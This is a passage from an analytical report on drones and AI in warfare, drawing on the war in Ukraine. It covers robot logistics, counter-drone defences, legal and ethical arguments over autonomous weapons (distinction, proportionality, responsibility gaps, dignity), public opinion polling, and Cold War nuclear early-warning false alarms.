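The most common FPV drones carry an explosive charge of up to 1.5 kilograms. A heavier charge needs a bigger drone, which costs more and is easier to shoot down. Ukraine's FP-2 carries 107 kilograms, but its designers had to give up the range of the earlier FP-1. A larger battery raises the same problem because it also adds weight.

Many targets can survive small warheads. The Institute for the Study of War judged that neither side's drones could destroy a bridge or a highway. According to Watling, suitably modified armoured vehicles can survive 10 to 15 FPV hits with repairable damage. He watched a Ukrainian platoon that had run four captured Russian tanks for more than a year, even though they took two to twelve hits per operation. The 0.6 in the worked example would have to be far lower against such a tank.

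Drone production depends on the supply of physical parts, however good the software is. Vision of Humanity reports that Ukraine built nearly five million drones in 2025, and that China makes 90% to 98% of the permanent magnets used in drone motors. China has tightened its export controls on rare earth minerals since 2025. Russia and Ukraine also buy most of their fibre-optic cable from China. The Kyiv Independent found that a 50-kilometre spool that once cost about $300 now costs around $2,500, seven times the price of a cheap radio-controlled drone. Russia relies on cable more heavily than Ukraine does, so the price rise has hurt Russia more.

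The need for people also limits the use of robots. Russia tried to recruit students as drone operators but met only 16% of its target in four months, according to a Ukrainian drone operator interviewed by the Kyiv Independent. In *Beyond the Body Count* (Global Security Review, 2026), Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau of the US Army writes that robotic forces still need operators, mechanics, analysts and supply staff. If those people work together on a few bases within range of enemy missiles, robots move the danger from the front line to the bases. Autonomy could reduce the number of operators, but damaged machines would still need mechanics.

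### Ground robots, supply and holding ground

Ukraine's ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January (Farrell's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026)). The vast majority were simple supply runs. Robots also evacuate the wounded, lay and clear mines, and sometimes attack. In one formation, the Third Army Corps, robots handled about 80% of front-line logistics, according to a battalion commander (EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026)).

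Part of this growth only replaces transport lost to enemy drones. Farrell explains that Russian FPV drones had effectively barred ordinary vehicles from supply runs and evacuations near the front. A robot that delivers water to a trench does a job that a lorry did in 2022, usually with a smaller load. But it keeps a driver out of danger, which matters a great deal to an army short of soldiers.

Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said in December that military losses had fallen by 25% over four months, even though his forces were attacking on two fronts (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine's military losses fell by 25% over past 4 months*). Robots were taking over more supply runs during that time and may well have contributed to the fall, but better tactics or weaker Russian attacks could also explain it.

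Robots suffer heavy losses. Ukraine claims to have hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, while its General Staff counts only 3,213 since 2022, as Vivdych (2026) notes in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*. The figures may differ because some robots survived being hit, or because two agencies count differently. Ukraine says the losses have forced Russia to use soldiers and armoured vehicles for supply runs again.

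Robots have been less successful in assaults. In autumn 2026 Ukraine reportedly sent 28 armed ground robots, without soldiers, against Russian positions near Lyman, but Russian drones stopped them. The robots carried automatic grenade launchers, anti-tank weapons and explosive charges, according to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, thinks the defeat matters little because Ukraine is producing tens of thousands of such machines and a later attack could succeed.

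Axe may be right that robots can reach the Russian line, but to hold a captured trench they would have to recharge, reload and repair themselves under fire, search dugouts, and deal with anyone who surrendered. Watling studied Ukrainian units that used armed robots to fire on the enemy from the side while infantry attacked, then sent fresh infantry to dig new positions. He concluded that infantry hold ground. A robot could guard an empty field for a few days, but holding a town also means dealing with the people who live there.

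### Countermeasures

Enemies look for ways to reduce the effect of new weapons. The Hoover Institution gives two older examples. Engineers designed lower, angled fortresses after cannon broke castle walls, and infantry learned to disperse after machine guns swept open fields. Russian troops now protect vehicles and trenches from drones with netting, spaced armour and short-range jammers, and RUSI considers their counter-drone defences the most formidable in the world, as Unmanned Airspace reports. Russia also targets drone pilots, and its strikes have forced Ukrainian pilots farther back, which reduces how far their drones can reach beyond the front.

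Interceptor drones have made it cheaper to defend against attack drones. On 13 and 14 May 2026 Russia launched 1,567 attack drones at Ukraine, and the Ukrainian Air Force said it shot down or otherwise stopped 1,473 of them, or 94%. A Ukrainian Sting interceptor costs around $2,300, according to the Kyiv Independent, while a basic Shahed attack drone costs at least $35,000. Ukraine could use five interceptors on each Shahed and still spend a third as much as Russia.

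Russia has since turned to faster, jet-powered drones. Drapatyi said in December that Ukraine was shooting down 80% of these and called the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation" for the air defence forces (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). At that rate, 20 drones in every hundred get through, compared with six at a rate of 94%. The two figures cover different mixes of drones, so they do not measure how much Ukraine's defences have weakened overall.

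Ukraine faces similar losses when it attacks. About 10% of its long-range drones reach their targets when they saturate or break through Russian air defences, according to a RUSI study summarised in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. But Russia has too many scattered sites to defend them all, and Ukraine has become better at finding undefended ones.

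A weapon that is easy to shoot down can therefore still be worth using. In the May raid Russia launched about 17 drones for each one that got through. At $35,000 per drone, each arrival cost nearly $600,000, which is too much to spend on hitting a lorry but good value if the target is a power station. Plichta studied Ukraine's long-range attacks from June 2022 to January 2025 and found that they did Russia severe harm even though the drones were vulnerable to air defence.

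### Have drones revolutionised war?

Stephen Biddle, an American political scientist, has argued for two decades that people debating military technology exaggerate how much war changes and overlook how much stays the same. His central idea is the "modern system", the methods troops use to limit their exposure to enemy fire, such as dispersing, using cover and moving while others suppress the enemy. On this view, new weapons are mostly a danger to armies that have not mastered these methods. Biddle (2023) argued in *Back in the Trenches* that new technology had not revolutionised the war in Ukraine.

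Watling's research gives Biddle some support. The best Ukrainian assault units spend days cutting off a position and wearing down its defenders, then attack with artillery, jamming, armour and infantry together, preferably in bad weather. Commanders told him that they lost 5% to 10% of the force when such attacks succeeded, compared with up to 50% in failed assaults without these methods. The estimates come from only two officers, and comparing successes with failures exaggerates the gap. Still, both sorts of unit faced the same drones, so method evidently made a large difference.

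Biddle's principle can hold even as almost everything about how troops apply it changes. Avoiding exposure now demands so much that armies look very different from those of 2022. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* found vehicle movement "difficult to impossible" within 15 kilometres of the front. Ukrainian surveillance detected 470 Russian tanks on the southern part of the front alone in May 2023, but only 23 within 70 kilometres of the whole front in the first 24 days of August 2025.

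In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) describe air warfare as a contest between hiders and finders, in which attackers try to avoid detection and defenders try to find them. They argue that drones are part of this contest and do not end it. They therefore conclude that drones do not favour the attacker, because air defences and jamming can stop them; do not cancel the advantage of stronger countries, because drones need expensive support and trained people; and do not end close combat, because ground troops can hide. They tested these conclusions on the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh.

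Ukraine's experience supports the conclusion about attackers, though for an unexpected reason. Drones have made attacks harder mainly by killing the attacking soldiers. In April 2026 Russia gained 141 square kilometres and, by Fedorov's count, lost 35,203 soldiers killed or seriously wounded, about 250 per square kilometre.

The conclusion about stronger countries has held up less well. Ukraine has used drones to make up for shortages of soldiers and artillery against a much larger enemy. But it needed expensive support, notably the Starlink satellite network, and Russia's loss of access to Starlink helped shift the drone war in Ukraine's favour. Close combat has also continued. Watling describes Russian soldiers creeping forward in groups of two to five under sheets that hide their body heat, and Ukrainians clearing trenches with grenades.

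Calcara and colleagues studied drones that weigh more than 600 kilograms, whereas FPV drones are small, cheap and expendable. In *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, Davis (2025) argues that such cheap drones create a "mass effect" that has transformed the character of war. He draws on Lanchester's laws, equations from the First World War. The best known is the square law, which defines a force's strength as the effectiveness of each weapon multiplied by the square of the number of weapons. Under this law, twice as many drones would match the enemy's weapons even if each drone were only a quarter as effective, since ¼ × 2² = 1.

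The square law assumes that every weapon can fight at once. In Jajcay's sector, crews were queuing for radio frequencies, so doubling the stock of drones would not have doubled the number in the air. Drones that flew themselves would come much closer to meeting that assumption. Mandle (2026) regards drones as an evolution within a longer information revolution, but allows that their revolutionary potential may depend on full autonomy.

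The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that several trends in Ukraine together already meet the criteria for a revolution in military affairs, which it defines as a structural shift in warfare. The case is strong by that definition, because drones have changed how both armies move, supply themselves and take casualties, but it is weak if a revolution must also make older weapons obsolete. Justin Bronk of RUSI told Forces News that drones increasingly help high-end weapons get through to their targets rather than replace them. Ukrainian units still want artillery because it works in fog and under jamming, and tanks because they can take hits meant for infantry.

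### Prediction and judgment

Economists call two goods complements if people use them together, as with printers and ink. When printers become cheaper, people want more ink. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) applies this idea to war. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which increases the need for its complements, good data and clear judgment about what to do. The paper concludes that greater reliance on AI will make people more important in war.

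The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* uses rain as an everyday example. A program can predict how likely rain is, but a person must decide whether staying dry is worth carrying an umbrella. In a military case, suppose software gives a 90% chance that a lorry is a disguised rocket launcher. A commander who thinks destroying a civilian lorry is nine times as bad as letting a launcher escape should attack only if the chance is above 90%. If the commander thinks it is only three times as bad, the threshold is 75%. Better software makes the estimate more accurate, but someone still has to decide how much worse one mistake is than the other.

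AI depends on data and human judgment, and war supplies both less reliably than business does. A shop can learn from millions of similar purchases by customers who aren't trying to deceive it, while an army may face a new enemy that builds decoys. Enemies also have more reason to attack human judgment as it becomes more valuable, which is one reason *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) calls it both an organisational strength and a strategic liability. Russia's targeting of drone pilots is a crude example of such an attack.

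Lack of data is a smaller obstacle than it was in 2022. Ukraine's military logs drone strikes and robot missions in a single combat system called Delta, and units that complete ground-robot missions earn points they can use to buy equipment. Few armies have ever had so much data on their own fighting. The data may become outdated quickly as both sides change their methods, and the points can lead units to favour missions that score well.

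Newer AI also does some of the work that Goldfarb and Lindsay assign to people. Language models can already weigh options and recommend one, though their advice in simulated crises has been erratic. A government that followed such advice would still have decided, perhaps carelessly, to accept the values built into the model. Human judgment therefore matters more when AI makes prediction easier, but it does not follow that armies will give people the time or authority to exercise it.

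### Political aims

Deciding what a war is for is the hardest judgment to hand to a machine. Fecteau draws on the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who held that war has its own "grammar", meaning the methods of fighting, but takes its logic from politics. Robots can change the methods of fighting a great deal without giving a government an aim that force can achieve.

Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, plans to have an Autonomous Warfare Command operating by October 2027. He named the project to create it after Agincourt, where English archers with longbows beat a larger French army in 1415. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, points out that France went on to win the Hundred Years' War.

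Ukraine's attacks on Russian oil show a similar gap between military and political results. Reuters estimated that drone strikes made Russia cut production by 300,000 to 400,000 barrels a day in April 2026, the sharpest monthly fall since the Covid pandemic. But the Kyiv Independent reports that Russia's oil revenue was higher than a year earlier, because the war in Iran had raised the world price and the United States had temporarily waived some sanctions. The strikes have hurt Russia in other ways, notably by affecting people who had been able to ignore the war. Better drones would let Ukraine hit more refineries, but would not let it control the oil price or American sanctions.

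## Whether a machine may decide to kill

An attack is lawful only if the laws of war allow its target, however accurate the weapon. Those laws require the people who plan and order attacks to check the target. Critics of autonomous weapons think no machine should take over that duty, while some roboticists and officers think machines could eventually perform it better than soldiers do.

### The duties of an attacker

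Most of the rules appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must assume that he is. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose methods that spare civilians, and call off an attack once it becomes clear that it would break the rules. Nobody may attack a person who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to defend himself, unless he keeps fighting or tries to escape.

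Human Rights Watch argues that these duties assume an attacker can foresee how a weapon will behave. If nobody can anticipate a weapon's effects, using it breaks the rules even if it harms no civilians.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a valley contains 100 fighters and 900 farmers who carry rifles to protect their animals. Software that only recognises rifles could not tell the two groups apart. Better software that analysed the men's movements might correctly label 90% of the fighters as fighters and wrongly label 10% of the farmers as fighters. It would then label 90 fighters and 90 farmers as fighters, so half of the people it attacked would be civilians. A soldier with the same error rates would do no better from movements alone, but he could also ask in the village or wait to see whether a man joined an ambush.

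A soldier too hurt to surrender is difficult for a different reason, because he cannot raise his hands or wave a white flag, the signs that software trained to recognise surrender would look for. A man lying still beside his weapon may be dying, asleep or waiting to shoot. The law permits an attack on a sleeping soldier but not on one whose wounds have disabled him. A human pilot looking at a blurred video often could not tell either. A ground robot could wait or move closer, but a small drone has only minutes of battery left and cannot take a prisoner.

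In the third case, a commander sends a drone to destroy a bridge that enemy tanks will cross within the hour, and expects the explosion to kill a family living beside it. The tanks then turn back. The bridge looks the same and the family is still there, but most of the military advantage has gone, so an attack that was lawful at launch may now be excessive. No camera on the drone could detect this, because only the enemy's route and the commander's plan have changed. The commander could stop the attack with a radio message, but jamming has cut the link.

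### The argument that machines cannot judge

The most common argument against delegation has three premises:

1. An attack is lawful only if someone has judged who the target is and whether the harm to civilians would be excessive.
2. Those judgments depend on context, intentions and values that a machine cannot grasp.
3. An autonomous weapon attacks without a person making them.

If all three are true, such a weapon obeys the law only by luck.

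According to GIGA (2026), a German research institute, telling fighters from civilians is easiest in demilitarised zones, which contain few civilians, harder on front lines, and hardest in cities, where fighters operate among residents. Ramos (2026), who led a platoon of US Army Rangers, gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Ramos argues that software only compares images with learned patterns, and that more data and computing power will not turn this into judgment.

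The second premise is easier to defend for today's weapons than for all future ones. Ramos shows that understanding what is happening on a street takes a lot of context, but does not show that software can never have that context, even if enemy deception slows the software's progress.

The third premise is also too simple, because people can make many of the judgments before launch. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, urges the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgment throughout an engagement instead of fixating on what an operator can do after activating the weapon. Judgment before launch may be enough at sea, but it is not enough in the case of the bridge, where the facts changed after launch.

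Proportionality raises a problem that better perception would not solve. Software might accurately predict that a strike will kill two civilians, but no measurement can show whether destroying a rocket launcher is worth two lives. The law sets no ratio, and reasonable commanders disagree. A commander could set a limit in advance for the machine to apply. A human would then be making the value judgment, but more crudely than if they were considering the particular case.

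GIGA adds that some systems keep learning after an army deploys them. Article 36 of the protocol requires states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful. This review is of little use if the software later changes. Armies can avoid this problem by freezing the software before the review, though the weapon would then adapt less well to the enemy.

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) argues against letting machines decide to kill without relying on the claim that they are incompetent. He finds an implicit requirement for human judgment in the laws of war, and infers a duty never to let a machine start using lethal force unless a person has determined that it is legitimate "in each and every case". This inference is doubtful because the relevant treaty dates from 1977, when only people could make such decisions, so its wording about human decisions does not show an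 intent to exclude machines. Asaro's duty would also forbid a ship's automatic gun from firing at a crewed aircraft without approval, a restriction many navies would reject.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a wrongful death for which no person can fairly be held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that learn, because neither their makers nor their operators can fully predict what they will do. Robert Sparrow applied it to weapons in 2007. His argument runs roughly as follows:

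1. A war can be just only if someone can fairly answer for the wrongful deaths in it.
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer for choices they could not predict.
3. The commander cannot fairly answer for choices he did not control.
4. The machine cannot answer for anything, because punishing it would mean nothing.

Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong. In a later paper, *Robots and Respect*, he notes that under the strongest definition, an autonomous system would be a moral agent, responsible for its own actions. No existing weapon is close to meeting that definition.

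The premise about commanders is the weakest. If a commander knows that a weapon makes a certain kind of mistake, he is responsible for launching it where that mistake is likely. If he has no idea what it will do, launching it near people is reckless, and he is responsible for that. In the Zaporizhzhia strike, for example, people sent a drone carrying explosives to a petrol station in a city, and they can be held responsible for that decision, whatever target the software then selected.

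A gap in responsibility remains when everyone took reasonable care and the weapon still did something nobody could have foreseen. Such accidents also happen with ordinary weapons, as when a missile has a hidden defect, and people don't usually conclude that missiles are immoral. But autonomous weapons could make them more common and spread responsibility so thinly among programmers, testers, buyers and officers that no one person deserves much blame.

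Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* cites a precedent involving landmines. After the 1998–2000 war between Eritrea and Ethiopia, a claims commission awarded Ethiopia $1.5 million for deaths and injuries from mines. The commission did not accept that Eritrea was free of responsibility because the mines worked without human oversight. The ruling is a good argument that a state cannot escape liability by blaming its machines, but the commission only ordered a government to pay and did not find any individual guilty.

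This difference matters because there is more than one kind of gap. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists four that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished: culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Compensation and a published inquiry could provide public accountability, but culpability requires a guilty person. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, which prosecutors could rarely prove if the weapon selected a target that the person who launched it did not expect. Castellanos-Jankiewicz therefore wants rules that cover more than individual intent.

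JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) also argues that the law of responsibility has fallen behind. It mentions the Bullfrog, a system the US Marine Corps selected in July 2026 that automatically tracks drones and aims firearms at them. Governments could narrow the gap by naming, before each launch, an officer who must answer for the result. Navies already hold captains responsible when a ship runs aground while they are asleep, and captains accept this when they take command. Sparrow could object that the named officer would only be a scapegoat, but the arrangement seems fair if the officer has real power to refuse the launch.

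The philosopher John Danaher argues that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome because they relieve people of tragic choices. That relief may be attractive in a hospital with too few ventilators, but it is less so in war, where the burden of deciding to kill is one reason people hesitate.

### The dignity argument

Some critics would object even to a weapon that never made a mistake and always had an officer to answer for it. Their reasoning is:

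1. Every person, including an enemy soldier, has a dignity that a killer must respect.
2. Respecting it requires whoever decides to kill to understand the value of the life and have a reason for ending it.
3. A machine cannot understand the value of a life.

It follows that killing by machine wrongs the victim even if a soldier could lawfully have killed the same person. Asaro holds this view, which Kahn (2022) calls "Prohibitionism". Human Rights Watch adds that algorithms reduce people to data points. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, called the use of unmanned systems in policing an "affront to human dignity", according to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018). The claim is stronger for police than for soldiers, because police may normally kill only to stop a particular threat to life, while soldiers may attack enemies simply because they are enemies.

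The premise about understanding would condemn much of ordinary war. An artillery crew firing at a map reference considers no particular person's life, and shelling shows its victims no more respect than a drone attack does. Defenders can reply that the gunners at least decided to kill whoever was there, but so did the people who launched the drone. *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Sharkey, 2018) reviews such criticisms, including those of the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher.

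The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller also objects that critics of autonomous weapons wrongly imagine the machine deciding as a person would. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) replies that the critics' argument holds even if the machine does not decide like a human, as long as it takes over a role that used to depend on human judgment. This answers Heller on how machines work, but it does not show that taking the role away from humans wrongs the victim.

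A better defence may be that people can show mercy. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany (2025) argues against autonomous weapons, even if they follow the rules better than people do, because they lack this capacity. Soldiers sometimes spare enemies whom the law allows them to kill, though an enemy can hardly rely on it. The poet Robert Graves recalled that in the First World War he had a German in his sights who was taking a bath. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the German.

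### Arkin's case for machines

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, thinks that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he gives six reasons. Robots do not have to protect themselves, so they can hold fire when unsure. They could have better sensors, and combine information from more sources before firing. They feel no fear or anger. They need not force new information to fit their expectations, as he believes the crew of the *Vincennes* did. They could also watch the soldiers beside them and report crimes.

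Arkin supports this with a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the Army Surgeon General's office. About 10% reported mistreating civilians, and 17% agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Only 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels.

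These figures show that soldiers are far from perfect, but the figures do not measure mistakes in choosing targets. They count mistreatment, defined as hitting or kicking people and damaging property needlessly. A drone that attacks from the air would not prevent such abuse by a patrol on the ground.

His best point is that a robot can take risks that nobody should ask a soldier to take. At a checkpoint, a frightened soldier may shoot at a car that fails to stop, while a robot could wait until the car is close enough to see who is inside. But this restraint depends on how people build and use the robot. The drones in the reported 2024 test near Chasiv Yar had no fear either, but their maker said they were meant to kill everything they saw.

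A robot without emotions would also lack a soldier's reluctance to kill. Arkin himself cites interviews with 400 American soldiers in the Second World War, of whom only 15% had fired at the enemy, although 80% had had the opportunity. Historians have since doubted those numbers, but if the numbers are even partly right, human reluctance to kill saved many lives that robots would have taken. *Crimes of Dispassion* points out that systematic violence was a feature of colonial wars, ethnic cleansing and genocide. Although a robot would not commit a massacre in anger, it would carry out an order to commit one unless someone had programmed it to refuse.

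Arkin admits that large problems remain, including telling fighters from civilians and turning the law into rules that a machine can use. An example reported in ASIS International's *Are Robot Soldiers More Ethical than Humans?* (2008) makes the second problem look easier than it is. A robot aircraft finds a tank at the entrance to a cemetery where civilians have gathered, holds fire, and later attacks another tank in a more remote place. Because the second tank has no civilians nearby, the robot never has to decide how many civilian deaths would be acceptable to destroy a tank.

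### Whether refusing a more accurate weapon costs lives

If robots became better than soldiers at sparing civilians, some civilians would die because militaries refused to use them. Arkin suggests in IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robotic Weapons Could Reduce Civilian Casualties* that using them might then be a moral imperative. Deptula likewise argues in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that well-designed weapons in experienced hands could improve compliance with the law, and that a ban would be counterproductive.

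This is a serious argument, and anyone who wants a ban should be able to say how many extra deaths would be too many. But greater accuracy in each attack does not guarantee fewer deaths overall. Suppose soldiers kill a civilian in 3% of attacks and machines do so in 2%. In 1,000 attacks, soldiers would kill 30 civilians and machines would kill 20. If machines made attacking so cheap and fast that an army carried out 2,000 attacks instead, they would kill 40. In this example, machines kill fewer civilians only if the number of attacks rises by less than half.

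The argument also omits the options between an unaided soldier and an unsupervised machine. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, recommends judging autonomy by its results, especially the number of mistaken attacks, instead of by how much control people have. By that standard, an army should also test software that warns a person about civilians but cannot fire. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* discusses ways to use AI to protect civilians. Refusing full autonomy would lead to little extra loss of life if the warning software prevents nearly as many deaths as a fully autonomous weapon would, but to more if people often override correct warnings.

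### The shooting in Khowst

Ramos argues for human control by describing his own mistake. In August 2009 his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He gave permission to fire, and his men shot at the wrong place. They wounded two Rangers, one with a bullet and the other with a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

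On accuracy, the incident supports Arkin more than Ramos. Ramos had air support, trained men and several sources of information, but human judgment still failed. His men were exhausted and expecting an enemy, and Arkin expects people to misread what they see in those conditions. More people and better cameras don't necessarily help. The Los Angeles Times article *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* describes a mistaken strike that involved people at four locations, including an analyst in Indiana and others at a base in Afghanistan.

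An autonomous weapon given only the same reports might well have fired in Khowst too, because every source agreed. Ramos lacked a reliable indication of where the other Rangers were. He accepts that AI combining sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome, but that is a case for giving the officer better information, which would still leave the decision with him.

The account supports Ramos's argument about responsibility. The man who made the decision knew he had made it and said so immediately, and his commander could question him about what went wrong. An autonomous weapon might have left a useful log, but there would have been nobody in his position to question. Ramos limits his conclusion to close combat on the ground, and allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

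### Which objections better technology could answer

| Objection | Could better technology answer it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon mistakes civilians for fighters | Yes, if realistic tests show fewer errors than soldiers make | Using it only where there are no civilians |
| It attacks the wounded or those surrendering | Largely, though some cases would stay ambiguous | A ban on targeting people |
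| It misses a change in the target's value | Yes, with a link that jamming cannot cut | Short flights and early expiry times |
| It cannot say how much civilian harm is too much | No, it can only apply somebody's answer | Limits set by a commander |
| Nobody can fairly be blamed | Only partly, through better records and predictability | Laws that name who must answer |
| A machine should not end a human life | No | Nothing short of a human decision |

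Campaigners who rely mainly on the errors of present weapons may have a weaker case as the software improves. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* avoids this problem by putting human dignity ahead of strategic and military concerns. But the dignity argument then has to hold even if autonomous weapons halve civilian deaths, and in that case few people would find it convincing unless they already thought that who decides to kill matters as much as who dies.

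### What the public thinks

Asaro wrote in 2012 that the vast majority of people think lethal systems should not be autonomous, but the best recent evidence is less clear. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults online for Jungherr and colleagues between January and March 2026, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). They also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

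| Country | AI finds supply routes in satellite images | AI identifies targets for air strikes | AI system destroys enemy units without human intervention | Agreement that machines should never decide on life and death without human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
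| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The fully autonomous system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain. Many people who agreed that machines should never decide on life and death evidently rated a machine that would do so fairly favourably. The wording probably explains part of this, since the question described a "defence system" that destroys "enemy units", which may have suggested tanks or missiles more than people. Respondents also tend to agree with broad moral statements.

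The averages may overstate support because they leave out people who gave no rating. The share who answered "cannot assess" for all six uses ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France, and people with stronger moral objections to lethal autonomy were more likely to rate none of them. Among those who gave ratings, moral objections lowered support for the autonomous system but made almost no difference to support for military AI in general. Belief in the benefits of AI predicted support for both much more strongly than moral objections did.

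Opinion polls have some bearing on the law, though they cannot settle whether machines may decide to kill. Where no treaty covers a case, Additional Protocol I protects people under "the dictates of public conscience", a phrase that campaigners cite against autonomous weapons. Respondents to this survey were uneasy about such weapons but not firmly against them. The survey did not include Ukraine, Russia or Israel, where people have more direct experience of military AI.

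## Nuclear early warning and its false alarms

An early-warning system consists of the satellites, radars, computers and crews that detect a missile attack and report it to commanders. It is a kind of decision-support system, because machines find and count the missiles while people decide whether to believe the count and how to respond. They have very little time, and it could be catastrophic either to fire at a country that has not attacked or to wait and lose their own forces.

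During the Cold War, American and Soviet early-warning systems both raised false alarms. The danger of each alarm depended on how quickly somebody found the error, and on whether the country's leaders planned to launch their missiles before or after the first warhead exploded.

### From a satellite to the president

Senators Hart and Goldwater described the US missile warning system in detail after it failed in June 1980. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), explains that infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor shortly after launch, and ground radars later track the missile. Because satellites and radars rely on different physical effects, a single natural event is unlikely to fool both.

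Four command posts assessed the data. NORAD, a joint American and Canadian command inside a mountain in Colorado, judged whether an attack was under way. The others were the Pentagon's command centre, its backup in Maryland, and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. All four received data directly from the satellites and from the coastal radars used to detect submarine-launched missiles. The other radars sent data only to NORAD, which passed on its analysis.

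When the data looked threatening or ambiguous, the command posts held a conference call. The calls had three levels, each involving more senior people than the one below.

| Conference | Who took part | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | duty officers at the four command posts | 3,703 routine, 147 about possible threats to North America |
| Threat assessment | senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
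| Missile attack | all senior leaders, including the president | none, then or earlier |

None of the 147 possible threats was an attack. Hart and Goldwater explained that other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look like a rocket motor in infrared. Engineers could make the satellites filter out more of these signals, but the satellites might then miss a real launch.

Computer system faults caused two of the four threat assessment conferences, in November 1979 and June 1980. In the other two, the sensors had detected real objects but the system assessed them wrongly. On 3 October 1979 a radar misidentified a spent rocket falling out of orbit as a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. The Pentagon telephoned William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at four in the morning. Odom later said the call made him wonder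 how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). In March 1980, Soviet forces launched four submarine missiles for training. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that one of them might hit an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

### How many minutes each stage leaves

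A missile fired from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on declassified records, gives the warning times different sensors provided.

| Sensor and type of missile | Warning before impact |
|---|---|
| Satellites, for missiles from Soviet territory | 25 to 30 minutes |
| Northern radars, for the same missiles | about 15 minutes |
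| Coastal radars of the 1960s, for submarine missiles | 3 to 7 minutes |

A president who wanted radar to confirm the satellite data would therefore lose about half of the incoming missiles' flight time before he could start deciding. Officers would also have to reach him by phone, and any order would have to reach the missile crews in time for them to fire. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, estimates that a president would have perhaps ten minutes to decide. Brzezinski assumed three to seven. Acting on satellite data alone would save 10 to 15 minutes, but the president would be acting without confirmation from a second kind of sensor.

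Missiles fired from submarines near the coast left even less time. In November 1979, American officers needed almost six minutes to rule out an attack, about as much warning as the older coastal radars would have given of a real one.

### Before, during or after the attack

Governments can plan to retaliate at three points. Under launch on warning, they fire on sensor data alone, before any enemy warhead has exploded. Under launch under attack, they wait for the first nuclear explosions and fire while other warheads are still arriving. They can also absorb the whole strike and retaliate with whatever weapons survive.

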